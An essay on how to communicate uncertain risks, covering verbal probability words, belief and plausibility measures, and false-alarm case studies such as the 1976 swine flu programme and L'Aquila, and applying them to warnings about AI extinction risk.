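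Speakers also face conflicting pressures. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes doctors who soften bad news by telling a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. An official warning about a deadly hazard may need strong language to get people's attention. Someone who hears that an AI catastrophe is "possible" has to guess whether the speaker is being tactful, trying to alarm them or speaking literally.

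### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Advisers sometimes leave out a range because they fear that admitting doubt will make them less credible. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020. One ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others were told in words that it was uncertain.

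People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A range shows how far off the figure might be, whereas a reader told only that a number "could be higher or lower" has to guess. These results are reassuring about official statistics, which describe measured quantities, but they are weaker evidence about forecasts of something that has never happened.

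Lauren Howe and colleagues came closer to that problem in 2019. They showed a national sample of Americans climate scientists' predictions of sea level rise. Some versions added the worst case, and others added both the best and the worst case. Compared with a version that gave neither, giving both cases increased people's trust in the scientists and their acceptance of the message, but giving only the worst case did not. The benefit of giving both disappeared when the scientists also admitted that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effect.

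This is awkward for anyone who warns about AI. A speaker who describes only the worst outcome uses the format that had no benefit in Howe's experiment. If she gives a range instead, she must add, to be honest, that the true risk may lie outside it, and that resembles the admission that cancelled the benefit. Making the admission is still better, because a legislator can't weigh a limitation that nobody has mentioned, but she shouldn't expect openness alone to win people over.

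A range of sea levels is also easier to understand than a range of probabilities, because someone can eventually measure the sea. If a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at "between 1% and 9%", no later measurement will show which value was right. If she thinks the two ends are equally likely, her average is 5%, and the expected loss from a $300 million catastrophe is $15 million, the same as if she had said 5%. The range doesn't change what a precaution is worth today, but it does show that her estimate could move a long way if she learned more, which may be a reason to pay for research before making an expensive decision.

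### Evidence for and evidence against

Intelligence agencies and the IPCC give a second rating, separate from the probability, to show how good the evidence is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because ODNI fears that readers will confuse them. When the evidence is limited and experts disagree, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to say so and to give neither a probability nor a confidence level. They also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

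Under those rules, a report on AI extinction would likely contain no probability. That may be the most honest answer, but officials don't always accept it. Kent describes what happens when an analyst tells them that something is impossible to estimate. They reply that they need the figure for planning and will ask someone who knows less if he won't supply it.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a compromise in which experts also put numbers on the evidence, using a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. If a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a man of murder, her testimony gives you 80% support for his guilt. It gives you no support for his innocence, because if she is unreliable, you have learned nothing about whether he did it. The theory counts the remaining 20% as ignorance.

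An expert on AI would similarly divide her judgement into three parts that add up to one:

- C is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen.
- N is the strength of the evidence that it will not.
- I is her ignorance, the part that the evidence doesn't settle.

Lohn calls C the belief in a catastrophe. Its plausibility is 1 − N, or C + I, which is everything the evidence against it has not ruled out. For the die with three hidden faces, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so the belief in a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6. To get a probability, Lohn ignores the unknown part, I, and divides C by C + N, which gives 1/3 for the die.

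Suppose two experts both put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%. The first has C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0. She thinks she knows everything relevant, so her belief and plausibility are both 0.25. The second has C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. Her probability is also 25% (0.001 divided by 0.004), but her belief is only 0.001 and her plausibility is 0.997, because she has hardly any evidence for or against a catastrophe. A legislator who asked only for the probability would think the experts agreed. By asking the extra questions, he learns that research could completely change the second expert's mind but could hardly change the first's.

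The difference also matters when Lohn combines several opinions. He imagines one expert who is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another who is 20% confident, using independent evidence. If the rest of their judgement is ignorance, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. The chance that both cases for it fail is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, so the combined belief is 0.32, higher than either expert's figure.

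If the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against a catastrophe, the experts' evidence for one combines to 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and their evidence against it combines to 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict between the experts. One standard rule discards the conflict and divides 0.03 by the remaining 0.71, which gives a belief of about 0.04. Another treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. So "15%" and "20%" can combine to give a belief of 32% or 3%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chooses. If the experts have read the same papers, the analyst needs a different method, closer to an average. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and the strange results they sometimes give are an important shortcoming.

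A decision-maker who had only the belief and plausibility would also struggle to choose. With the second expert's figures, the expected loss from a $300 million disaster could be anything from $300,000 to $299 million. To compare that with the price of a precaution, he needs a single probability, and Lohn's formula for it can give odd results. If an expert has a little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, with C = 0.01 and I = 0.99, the formula gives a probability of 100%. Dividing her ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 50%. Neither figure is much use for setting a budget, because almost all of it comes from the rule for handling ignorance.

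Familiar words can still be misunderstood, as "possibility" was by the officials of 1951, so the familiarity of "belief" and "plausibility" may be less of an advantage than Lohn suggests. A senator who hears that a catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" could easily take it as nearly certain, when the expert meant that she had almost no evidence against it. Lohn expects that alarmingly large plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy. That could be a reasonable response to ignorance, but only if the senator knows he is responding to ignorance. Lohn does not claim that the new figures would be more accurate than probabilities, since both try to quantify something that may be unknowable.

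Policymakers can still ask Lohn's two extra questions without using his mathematics. An expert could answer "about 3%, with weak evidence for it and weak evidence against". A legislator can use the 3% to calculate an expected loss, and can tell from the weak evidence that next year's figure may be very different.

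## What changes when a warning says "might" instead of "will"?

Many warnings contain no probability. People hear that a river "will", "may", "can", "could" or "might" flood, and they have to guess from the verb how likely that is. A mayor who says the river "might" flood this year is right whether the chance is one in a thousand or nine in ten. If she says it "will" flood, she is claiming to be nearly sure, and she is wrong if it doesn't.

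The sceptics and the concerned group in the forecasting collaboration could all accept the sentence "AI might cause an existential catastrophe", but hardly any of them could accept it with "will" in place of "might". Changing the verb therefore changes the claim, whereas a framing effect in the strict sense leaves the information the same. A speaker with a credence of 5% who writes "will" to get attention is saying something she doesn't believe. If she is nearly certain and writes "might" to sound reasonable, she also misreports her view, though readers are unlikely to notice.

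It is harder to know what listeners make of these verbs. Psychologists have studied that mostly with laptops, cigarettes and the weather.

### What people mean by "can" and "will"

In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people how much a product's performance varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it using "can" or "will". When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours, the minimum, or 2.5 hours, a middle value, but that it "can" last 3.5 hours, the maximum. Any qualifier they added was usually "at least" or "about" with "will", and "up to" with "can". People followed the same pattern for bad events as for good ones.

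In a further experiment, people took "will" to mean that an outcome was certain or, more often, just probable. They took "can" to mean "possible", but still tended to think the outcome was probable. So speakers use "can" for outcomes at the far end of the range, which are usually rare, but listeners think these outcomes are fairly likely.

Suppose out of every 100 floods on a river, five do $300 million of damage and the other 95 do $100 million, for an average of $110 million. An engineer who says a flood "can do $300 million of damage" is right, but a councillor who takes this to mean that half of all floods are that bad will expect an average of $200 million, and may pay for a much bigger levee than the town needs.

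The same person can call an unlikely outcome "possible" and then overestimate its probability. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, describe an earlier study in which people looked at a set of sea level forecasts and said that a rise of 45 cm was "possible". Only 10% of the forecasts showed that rise, but when the researchers asked the same people how likely it was, they said 50%.

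Speakers also choose which extreme to mention to suit the listener. In another earlier experiment, people told someone letting a flat the highest price it could fetch, and someone looking for a flat the lowest price it could cost. Likewise, when an AI company tells investors what its systems can do and a campaigner tells a senator, they may be describing opposite ends of the same range.

In the 2023 study, 114 British residents saw the battery results and completed the sentence "It is … that the battery … will last for … hours" with any probability word and any number. Most people chose the value that occurred most often, and only 15% of the usable answers about batteries named an extreme value. The most common probability words were "likely" and "expected". In a later experiment, the most frequent value was not the middle one, and 70% still chose it. The preference for extremes therefore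 seems specific to certain words, such as "possible" and "unlikely". Because the sentence already contained "will", participants couldn't choose "can" instead, so the study doesn't overturn the earlier finding about those verbs.

Avoiding "can" would not stop people from overestimating, though. On average, participants in the first experiment judged the outcome they had picked to be 64% likely, about twice as likely as the chart showed.

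In their last three experiments, Juanchich and colleagues found that people judged predictions of the most common outcome more useful and predictions of extreme outcomes more interesting. This may help explain why worst cases so often reach the headlines. But the most common outcome is a bad guide to rare disasters. The most likely number of serious floods in any one year is zero, so a town that planned only for the most likely outcome would not build a levee.

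### Tests on cigarettes and alcohol

From 2003 to 2016, the European Union's warning on snus, a moist tobacco used in Sweden, read that the product "can damage your health". Since then it has read "damages your health", according to *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)*.

Katz, Byrne and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of change directly in *Testing the Effects of Certain versus Hypothetical Language in Health Risk Messages*. They showed cigarette warnings with pictures to 317 adult smokers and 321 middle-school pupils from low-income communities. Some warnings used the plain present tense, as in "smoking causes cancer", and others used "may", "can" or "will".

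Men who smoked believed more strongly in the health risks after reading warnings in the present tense than after reading the other wordings, but women who smoked did not. Pupils believed more strongly in the risks after reading "may" than after reading the present tense. Pupils with stronger beliefs about the risks were also less open to trying cigarettes, but this doesn't show that "may" would keep anyone from smoking.

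The result for men is tentative. If the adults were divided evenly by sex and wording, each group had only about 40 people, and with groups that small, a difference that appears in one sex but not the other can easily be due to chance. The result for the pupils is a reason not to assume that the firmest wording always works best.

One reason it might not is reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to limit their freedom. Rohde, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured reactance in an experiment with 799 American adults, reported in *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk messages*. About half read a message such as "Drinking alcohol causes cancer", and the rest read the same message with "may" added. All participants then rated how much they agreed that the message was manipulative, overblown and annoying.

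Leaving out "may" made people rate the link between alcohol and cancer 0.43 points more certain on a five-point scale, and rate alcohol 0.24 points more likely to cause cancer. It also irritated them more. Rohde and colleagues estimate that without this irritation the gains would have been 0.54 and 0.37 points, so irritation reduced the first gain by about a fifth and the second by about a third. These estimates are less secure than the overall gains because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the level of irritation.

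The firmer wording also did less to convince heavy drinkers that the link was certain, although they had the most reason to take notice. Nobody has shown that AI warnings work in the same way, but if they do, dropping the "may" would do least to persuade the people whose work the warning criticises.

Another problem is that the questions began "Based on this message", so a participant could report that the message made the link sound certain without believing it herself. Katz and colleagues measured what people believed about the risks, which is closer to what a health ministry wants to know.

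The cigarette label "Smoking causes cancer" is true even though many smokers never get cancer, because it describes what happens across millions of people. A writer warning about AI can't use the present tense this way, because human extinction could happen only once and there is no group of cases to describe. The writer has to predict that AI will cause extinction or say that it may.

### When the loss itself is uncertain

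The effect of uncertainty may also depend on what the rest of the message emphasises. In *The future that may (or may not) come*, Morton, Rabinovich and colleagues (2011) tested this with climate change predictions in two studies, with 88 and 120 people. Greater uncertainty made people less willing to change their own behaviour when the message emphasised possible losses, but more willing when it emphasised that the losses might not happen. The second study traced this pattern to efficacy, the feeling that one's actions will make a difference.

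For the levee, this is roughly the difference between saying "the town might lose 200 homes" and "the town might not have to lose 200 homes". Both speakers admit they don't know what will happen, but the second gives people more reason to feel they could affect the outcome.

These studies were small and measured intentions rather than actions. Gustafson and Rice ran a much larger experiment, with 2,247 Americans, in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*. They tested four ways of presenting scientific uncertainty about climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food, and dangerous machinery. These mostly made no significant difference to what people believed, how credible they found the message or what they intended to do. The exception was that uncertainty about whether scientists agree sometimes had a small negative effect.

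The two results are compatible. Morton and colleagues found that uncertainty pushed people in opposite directions depending on the frame, so an experiment that doesn't vary the frame could miss both effects. Still, the larger study is a reason to expect modest effects. Its result is also awkward for warnings about AI, because disagreement among experts is a large part of the uncertainty there and an honest speaker has to mention it.

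### Saying that you are certain

Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, found in nine studies with 2,784 people that speakers who say they are certain of an estimate often seem less certain. A speaker who is convinced of a danger may therefore weaken her warning by adding that she is certain. In one scenario, two men estimate driving distances. Alfred says that a town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says, "I am certain" that another town is 50 miles away. In each of two studies, 58% of people thought Alfred was more confident.

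A plausible explanation is that people don't usually vouch for things that nobody doubts. Someone looking out of the window says that it is raining without adding that she is certain. In another scenario, a speaker gave the time at night. When she just stated it, 70% of readers thought she had checked, but when she added "I am certain", only 28% did, and the rest thought she was guessing.

Saying "it is certain" can make a speaker seem more trustworthy than saying "I am certain". Participants compared two climate scientists, one who stated a forecast of sea level rise plainly and another who said "it is certain". Of 323 people, 212 found the second more trustworthy. In another group, the second scientist said "I am certain" instead, and only 124 of 299 people found that scientist more trustworthy. "It is certain" sounds like a report on the evidence, whereas "I am certain" draws attention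 to one person's opinion.

Comparing two speakers may exaggerate this, because the reader can see that one of them left certainty out. In the final study, each person therefore read only one version of a forecast of warming in Australia. On average, they put the chance of it coming true at 69% when the scientist stated it plainly, 65% when he said "I am certain" and 74% when he said "it is certain". The last two figures differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the first.

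"Certain" can also make a number vaguer. In a problem like the disease experiment, some people read that a plan would save 200 lives, and others read that it was certain to save 200. Among those who chose the plan, 9% of the first group and 39% of the second thought it might save anywhere from 200 people to all 600, apparently because they took 200 as a guaranteed minimum.

Admitting doubt had one clear benefit. When Bruno said he was not certain and was then wrong by ten miles, people rated him 5.3 out of 7 for correctness. They rated Alfred, who made an equally large error without any caveat, 2.3.

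### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"?

A speaker who uses a verbal probability instead of these verbs still has to choose what to draw attention to. "There is a small chance of a flood" and "a flood is unlikely" can stand for the same probability, but the first makes people think about a flood happening and the second about it not happening. Psychologists call this directionality and test for it by asking people to finish sentences. People usually complete "There is a small chance of a flood, because…" with a reason for a flood, such as heavy rain, and "A flood is unlikely, because…" with a reason against one.

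Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people in Britain. In the second, 481 people read either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. Yet 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the event might not happen, compared with 20% of the other group. People focused less on the event when they read "unlikely", even though they took it to mean a higher probability.

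People also used the wording to judge whether a scientist disagreed with his colleagues. When a scientist in a round-table discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% of people thought he disagreed, compared with 22% when he said there was "a small possibility" of it. This inference makes sense because people often use "unlikely" to correct someone in ordinary conversation. In an earlier study, people tended to call a 30% chance "unlikely" if someone had just said 50%, but "a chance" if someone had just said 10%.

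The fifth experiment attributed all the statements to the IPCC and added a numerical version:

| Statement about global warming of 3 °C | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | People who focused on its happening | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
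| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The wording greatly affected how much agreement people perceived and what they focused on, but it did not significantly affect how concerned they were, as Juanchich and colleagues had expected it would. One participant remarked that "unlikely" could be alarming because it sounds as though the speaker is denying a serious problem.

The sixth experiment, with 873 people, had a different result. People were more concerned after reading "a small probability" than after reading "unlikely", for forecasts of both temperature and winter rain. In an earlier experiment, people playing a computer game evacuated less often when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". Directionality can therefore affect concern, and perhaps action, but one large experiment found no effect on concern, so a campaigner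 can't count on this effect.

Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases like "a small probability" for outcomes that have scientific support, partly because "unlikely" makes scientists seem to agree less than they do. This is good advice for climate forecasts that most scientists accept. It fits AI less well because AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction. Readers who take "unlikely" as a sign of disagreement would be right, and a phrase that made the disagreement less apparent would mislead them.

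A sceptic and a worried expert can therefore both defend their usual wording, because each phrase conveys the speaker's advice as well as an estimate. A sceptic who thinks the chance is 0.1% and that people can safely ignore it can say "very unlikely", while a colleague who thinks the chance is 3% and that governments should prepare can say "a small chance".

### Three ways of warning about AI

The 2023 statement by AI company heads and researchers used neither "might" nor "will". Its only firm claim was that the world should reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", which could be a risk of any size. The phrase has the same directionality as "a small chance", because it draws attention to extinction rather than survival.

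Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with no "might" and no "we are certain". Judging by Teigen and Juanchich's findings, leaving out "we are certain" probably helps, because readers tend to assume that a plain statement is based on something the speaker has checked. That assumption is more reliable for a statement about driving distance than for one about human extinction, because nobody can check a prediction of extinction in advance.

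The title also begins with "if". A reader could accept it completely and still have a low p(doom) because she thinks nobody will build the superhuman AI it refers to. Someone who remembers only the second half of the title will mistake it for an unconditional prediction.

The Harvard survey gives some idea of what people thought after a talk and discussion about the book, but it can't show how the title affected their views. The organisers surveyed people before and after the event and matched both sets of answers for 89 of them. There was no control group of similar people who answered twice without attending. Any change might have come from the arguments, the speaker, other people's reactions, or a wish to give the answer the organisers seemed to want. To isolate the title's effect, the organisers would have had to present the same talk under different titles to randomly chosen groups.

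In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, instead gave a number for the risk, "over 10%". Headline writers turned this into a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone.

That version states the uncertainty twice, once with the number and once with the verb. A weather forecaster says there is a 10% chance that it will rain, not a 10% chance that it could rain, because the 10% already allows for a dry day. Taken literally, the headline is about whether AI will become able to kill everyone. Someone might think there is a 60% chance of that but only a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, because people may keep such an AI under control.

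Many readers probably ignore the "could" and take the figure as 10%. But a reader who treats "could" as a further doubt, meaning about 50%, would end up with 5%. Dropping "over" also lowers the figure. "Over 10%" gives only a minimum, which fits both 11% and 40%, so a legislator who wanted to calculate an expected loss would have to ask Hubinger for a best estimate. An accurate headline would have been hardly any longer: "Researcher puts chance that AI will kill everyone at over 10%". The "will" doesn't exaggerate the risk, because the headline already gives its probability.

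It also matters whether a warning gives the probability that something will happen or the probability that it won't. A critic of Hubinger could correctly restate a 10% chance of extinction as a 90% chance that AI will not kill everyone. In the IPCC experiment, 79% of people who read a numerical probability of 3 °C of warming focused on the warming happening, compared with 39% of those who read that it was likely not to happen. Readers of the two statements about AI might well differ in the same way.

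No published randomised experiment appears to have changed only the verb in a warning about AI. The nearest evidence comes from warnings about cigarettes and alcohol, which, unlike AI catastrophe, people know from experience and can choose to avoid. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same sentence with "will", "could" or "might", and give a fourth group a version with a numerical probability. They would need to ask readers how worried they were and what probability they thought the speaker had in mind. If researchers measured only worry, they might recommend the verb that worried readers most, even if it was the one readers had misunderstood most.

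## What happens to trust when the catastrophe does not come?

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 10%, a more sceptical one puts it at 0.1%, and no catastrophe occurs. The first forecaster gave this outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%, so it is only weak evidence against the first, though many people would conclude that she was wrong. The likelihood ratio, which is the first forecaster's figure divided by the sceptic's, measures how far the outcome should shift a listener's trust towards the sceptic. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.90.

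A listener who began the year thinking the worried forecaster and the sceptic were equally likely to be right should have a credence of about 47% in the worried one after a year without a catastrophe. If each year is a separate chance at the same odds, ten quiet years would lower his credence in her to 26%, because the probability she gave to ten such years is only about 0.35 times the sceptic's (0.90 multiplied by itself ten times). One catastrophe would move him much further the other way, because she gave it a probability a hundred times higher than the sceptic did.

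People often treat a single false alarm as proof that the warning was wrong. (A false alarm here is any warning of an event that then does not occur, even if the warning was justified.) One likely reason is that they never heard the probability, because most warnings reach the public as advice, such as to leave home or have an injection, without a percentage. Others heard that the event was possible and took that to mean probable, as people did with "can" in Teigen and Filkuková's experiments. Only a speaker who said that the catastrophe "will" come has been proved wrong, but listeners may not remember who said what.

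A successful precaution can look like a false alarm too. People can see the water against a levee that holds back a flood, but they see nothing when engineers repair a computer program before it fails. Someone who thinks the danger was imaginary and someone who thinks the repair worked would both have predicted that nothing would go wrong, so the absence of a failure can't show which of them is right.

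### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976, doctors found a new influenza virus among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One recruit had died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Government advisers on vaccination met on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a 1978 report by Neustadt and Fineberg for the next health secretary, found that most of the advisers had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none of them argued for a figure at the meeting.

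Three days later David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), finished a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability, the official answered "Unknown". Mathews reasoned that this meant more than zero, and that no politician could defend having done nothing if the pandemic came. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

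*Cooper Endorses*, the chapter of the report that describes this exchange, points out that Mathews had also merged the question of whether the virus would spread with the question of whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. An adviser who gave each possibility a 2% chance would have put the chance of another 1918 at one in 2,500.

President Ford was more careful when he announced the programme on 24 March, saying that nobody knew how serious the threat was. But he also asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child". A person is either vaccinated or not, so the public received a plain instruction to get vaccinated, whatever the odds.

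Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October, three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh soon after injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. A CDC official then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies die on any given day, so a few were bound to die just after a vaccination. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. CDC staff had expected such deaths, but officials hadn't prepared the public, partly because they feared discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

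Officials ended the programme on 16 December because doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. Most people would have accepted that risk during a pandemic, but the programme had vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a disease that had hardly appeared.

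The advisers had themselves put the chance of no pandemic at 80% to 98%. The press called the programme a fiasco anyway, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that journalists had considered CDC almost the last federal agency above suspicion, but no longer did. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed a new kind of prevention. They thought the effect on the wider public was small, though they admitted nobody had good information about it.

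Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defended the decision by arguing that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, and that the programme's $137 million was tiny beside the cost of a pandemic. The absence of a pandemic doesn't refute this defence. They are less convincing when they blame others for bringing up 1918, because Sencer listed that year's deaths among the opening facts of his own memo.

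Their defence also doesn't show that the government had to decide on manufacture and injection together. At the March meeting, an adviser, Russell Alexander, asked when it would make sense to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer could have ordered the vaccine and made the injections depend on "a trigger everyone could understand", such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Sencer's staff had rejected stockpiling because immunity takes two weeks to develop, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. If the pandemic had come, more people might have died because of the wait. If it hadn't, the public would have seen that officials were still following their plan when they withheld the injections.

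### L'Aquila, 2009

The fear of raising a false alarm can also lead officials to deny a danger. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in L'Aquila, a city in one of Italy's most dangerous earthquake zones. A laboratory technician added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method that scientists don't accept. On 31 March, the government sent a committee of experts to meet in the city. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) reports that the seismologist Enzo Boschi told the meeting that a major earthquake was unlikely in the short term but could not be totally excluded.

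The public heard something different. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told journalists that there was "no danger" and that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, which seems to be wrong. He agreed with a journalist that people should have a glass of wine. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, officials said at the press conference after the meeting that the scientists thought no major earthquake was on the way. The committee didn't publish a statement of its own.

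The earthquake came on 6 April and killed 309 people. Vincenzo Vittorini, a local surgeon, grew up in a family that spent the night outdoors after every tremor. When a strong one came on the evening of 5 April, he remembered the reassurances and persuaded his wife and daughter to stay inside. Both died. Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial-for Failing to Communicate Well?* reports that he later told journalists that residents never expected a prediction and only wanted clearer information so they could make their own choices.

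Officials could have told residents the odds of a major earthquake and let them decide for themselves what to do. Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues had studied swarms of tremors in three other parts of Italy and found that a medium-sized shock was followed by a major earthquake within days about 2% of the time. Evacuating a city at those odds would be hard to justify, because about 49 out of 50 alerts would be false alarms. Sleeping in the car is much less disruptive, and Sandman (2012) notes in *Convicting and Maybe Imprisoning Scientists for Bad Risk Communication* that many residents already slept outdoors when the tremors were bad.

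In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. *A lesson from L'Aquila* (2012) gives the sentence as six years each. An appeal court later cleared the scientists and shortened De Bernardinis's sentence. The earthquake had proved "no danger" wrong, but not Boschi's more careful statement, which hardly anyone outside the meeting had heard. Even before the trial, Boschi said he had stopped giving journalists his opinion.

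### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers handled a similar probability differently in 2025, publishing it and repeatedly revising it in public. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local region. NASA's estimates of the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032, listed in BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025), rose from 1.2% to 2.3%, 2.6% and then 3.1% on 18 February. They fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after that, and 0.005% by 23 February. The peak was the highest that NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

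The astronomers' method often makes the estimated chance of an impact rise before it falls to zero, which may look as though they panicked and then changed their minds. If an asteroid could be on any of 100 equally likely paths, and one of them hits the Earth, the chance of an impact is 1%. If new observations rule out 60 of the paths that miss, the chance rises to one in 40, or 2.5%. Further observations will probably rule out the path that hits, and the chance will drop to zero.

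Even when the estimated risk peaked, the asteroid had a 97% chance of missing. Astronomers had said beforehand that a miss was the most likely outcome (Michigan Public, *The odds of a 'city-killer' asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero*, 2025). They hadn't asked the public to do anything, so nobody could resent a needless evacuation. Without surveys from before and after, we can't tell whether trust in astronomers changed, but anyone who had followed the figures had little reason to feel misled.

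AI forecasters can also publish a number and say in advance what would change it, but they have no equivalent of the telescope observations that settled the matter within days. NASA and ESA also nearly agreed, with peak estimates of 3.1% and 2.8% according to CBS News, whereas the two groups of AI forecasters in Lohn's example differed by a factor of 250.

### The year-2000 bug

A warning that people acted on is harder to judge. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared the programs would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. The US government estimated that it had spent $8.34 billion on the problem, according to Young's *Reflection on Y2K*. There was little disruption on 1 January 2000, and the economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory".

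Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent specifically on the Y2K bug was wasted, and that by early 1999 there was enough evidence to justify fixing systems only as they failed. Countries that had done little to prepare had hardly more trouble than those that had done a lot. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that many of the countries that had done little relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* credited American preparation, but found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

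The comparison between countries is better evidence than the quiet New Year in America, which both sides could explain. But the countries with the most to lose probably also prepared the most, so the comparison gives only some reason to think that governments overspent, and it can't show that the Y2K bug was harmless.

### What repeated false alarms do

One false alarm is only weak evidence against a forecaster, but the evidence grows stronger over a long series, and people may stop responding. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, in Nautilus, describes repeated false evacuation alarms in the town of Carnation. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would still feel a rush of panic at an alarm, but would wait to find out whether it was real.

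Tornado warnings provide evidence on a larger scale. About three-quarters of American warnings are false alarms, and the share varies by area. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* uses this variation in a statistical model of deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average area and a noticeably worse one).

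The model does not show whether people who have sheltered for nothing are slower to shelter again, which would be the obvious explanation. It is based on casualties, not on what people did when they heard the warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that it did not account for. Surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States also cast doubt on the idea that false alarms make the public complacent.

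An experiment can isolate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked 354 people to manage a town's roads through a series of winter nights. Each night, participants saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to pay for salt or risk ice. The researchers varied the number of false alarms and found a moderate cry-wolf effect, in which more false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice. People trusted the warnings more, and were more likely to comply, when the forecast included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

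*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2016) reports a similar result from a game in which players had to decide whether to act on a warning. More players acted when they were given probabilities than when they were given a recommendation alone, and forecasts that gave both had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster used the probabilities to reach a recommendation did not work as well as giving the probabilities.

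These results make sense, because if the morning turns out dry, "a 30% chance of ice" is still a reasonable forecast, but "salt the roads" looks like a mistake. The results probably overstate how much giving a probability would protect someone who warns about AI. The players made many decisions and could learn from experience how far to trust the forecasts, which nobody can do with forecasts of human extinction.

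### Crying wolf about AI

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe cover decades, so a few quiet years are even weaker evidence than in the opening example. Suppose the worried forecaster's 10% and the sceptic's 0.1% cover the whole period from now to 2100, and each spreads the risk evenly. Her risk is then about 0.14% a year. After ten quiet years the likelihood ratio would be about 0.99, so a critic who said in 2036 that she had been wrong for a decade would have almost no case. The critic's case would be slightly better if she had put the whole 10% on the next two years.

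Another difficulty with warnings of extinction is that their public record can only consist of false alarms, because nobody would be left to credit a forecaster who turned out to be right.

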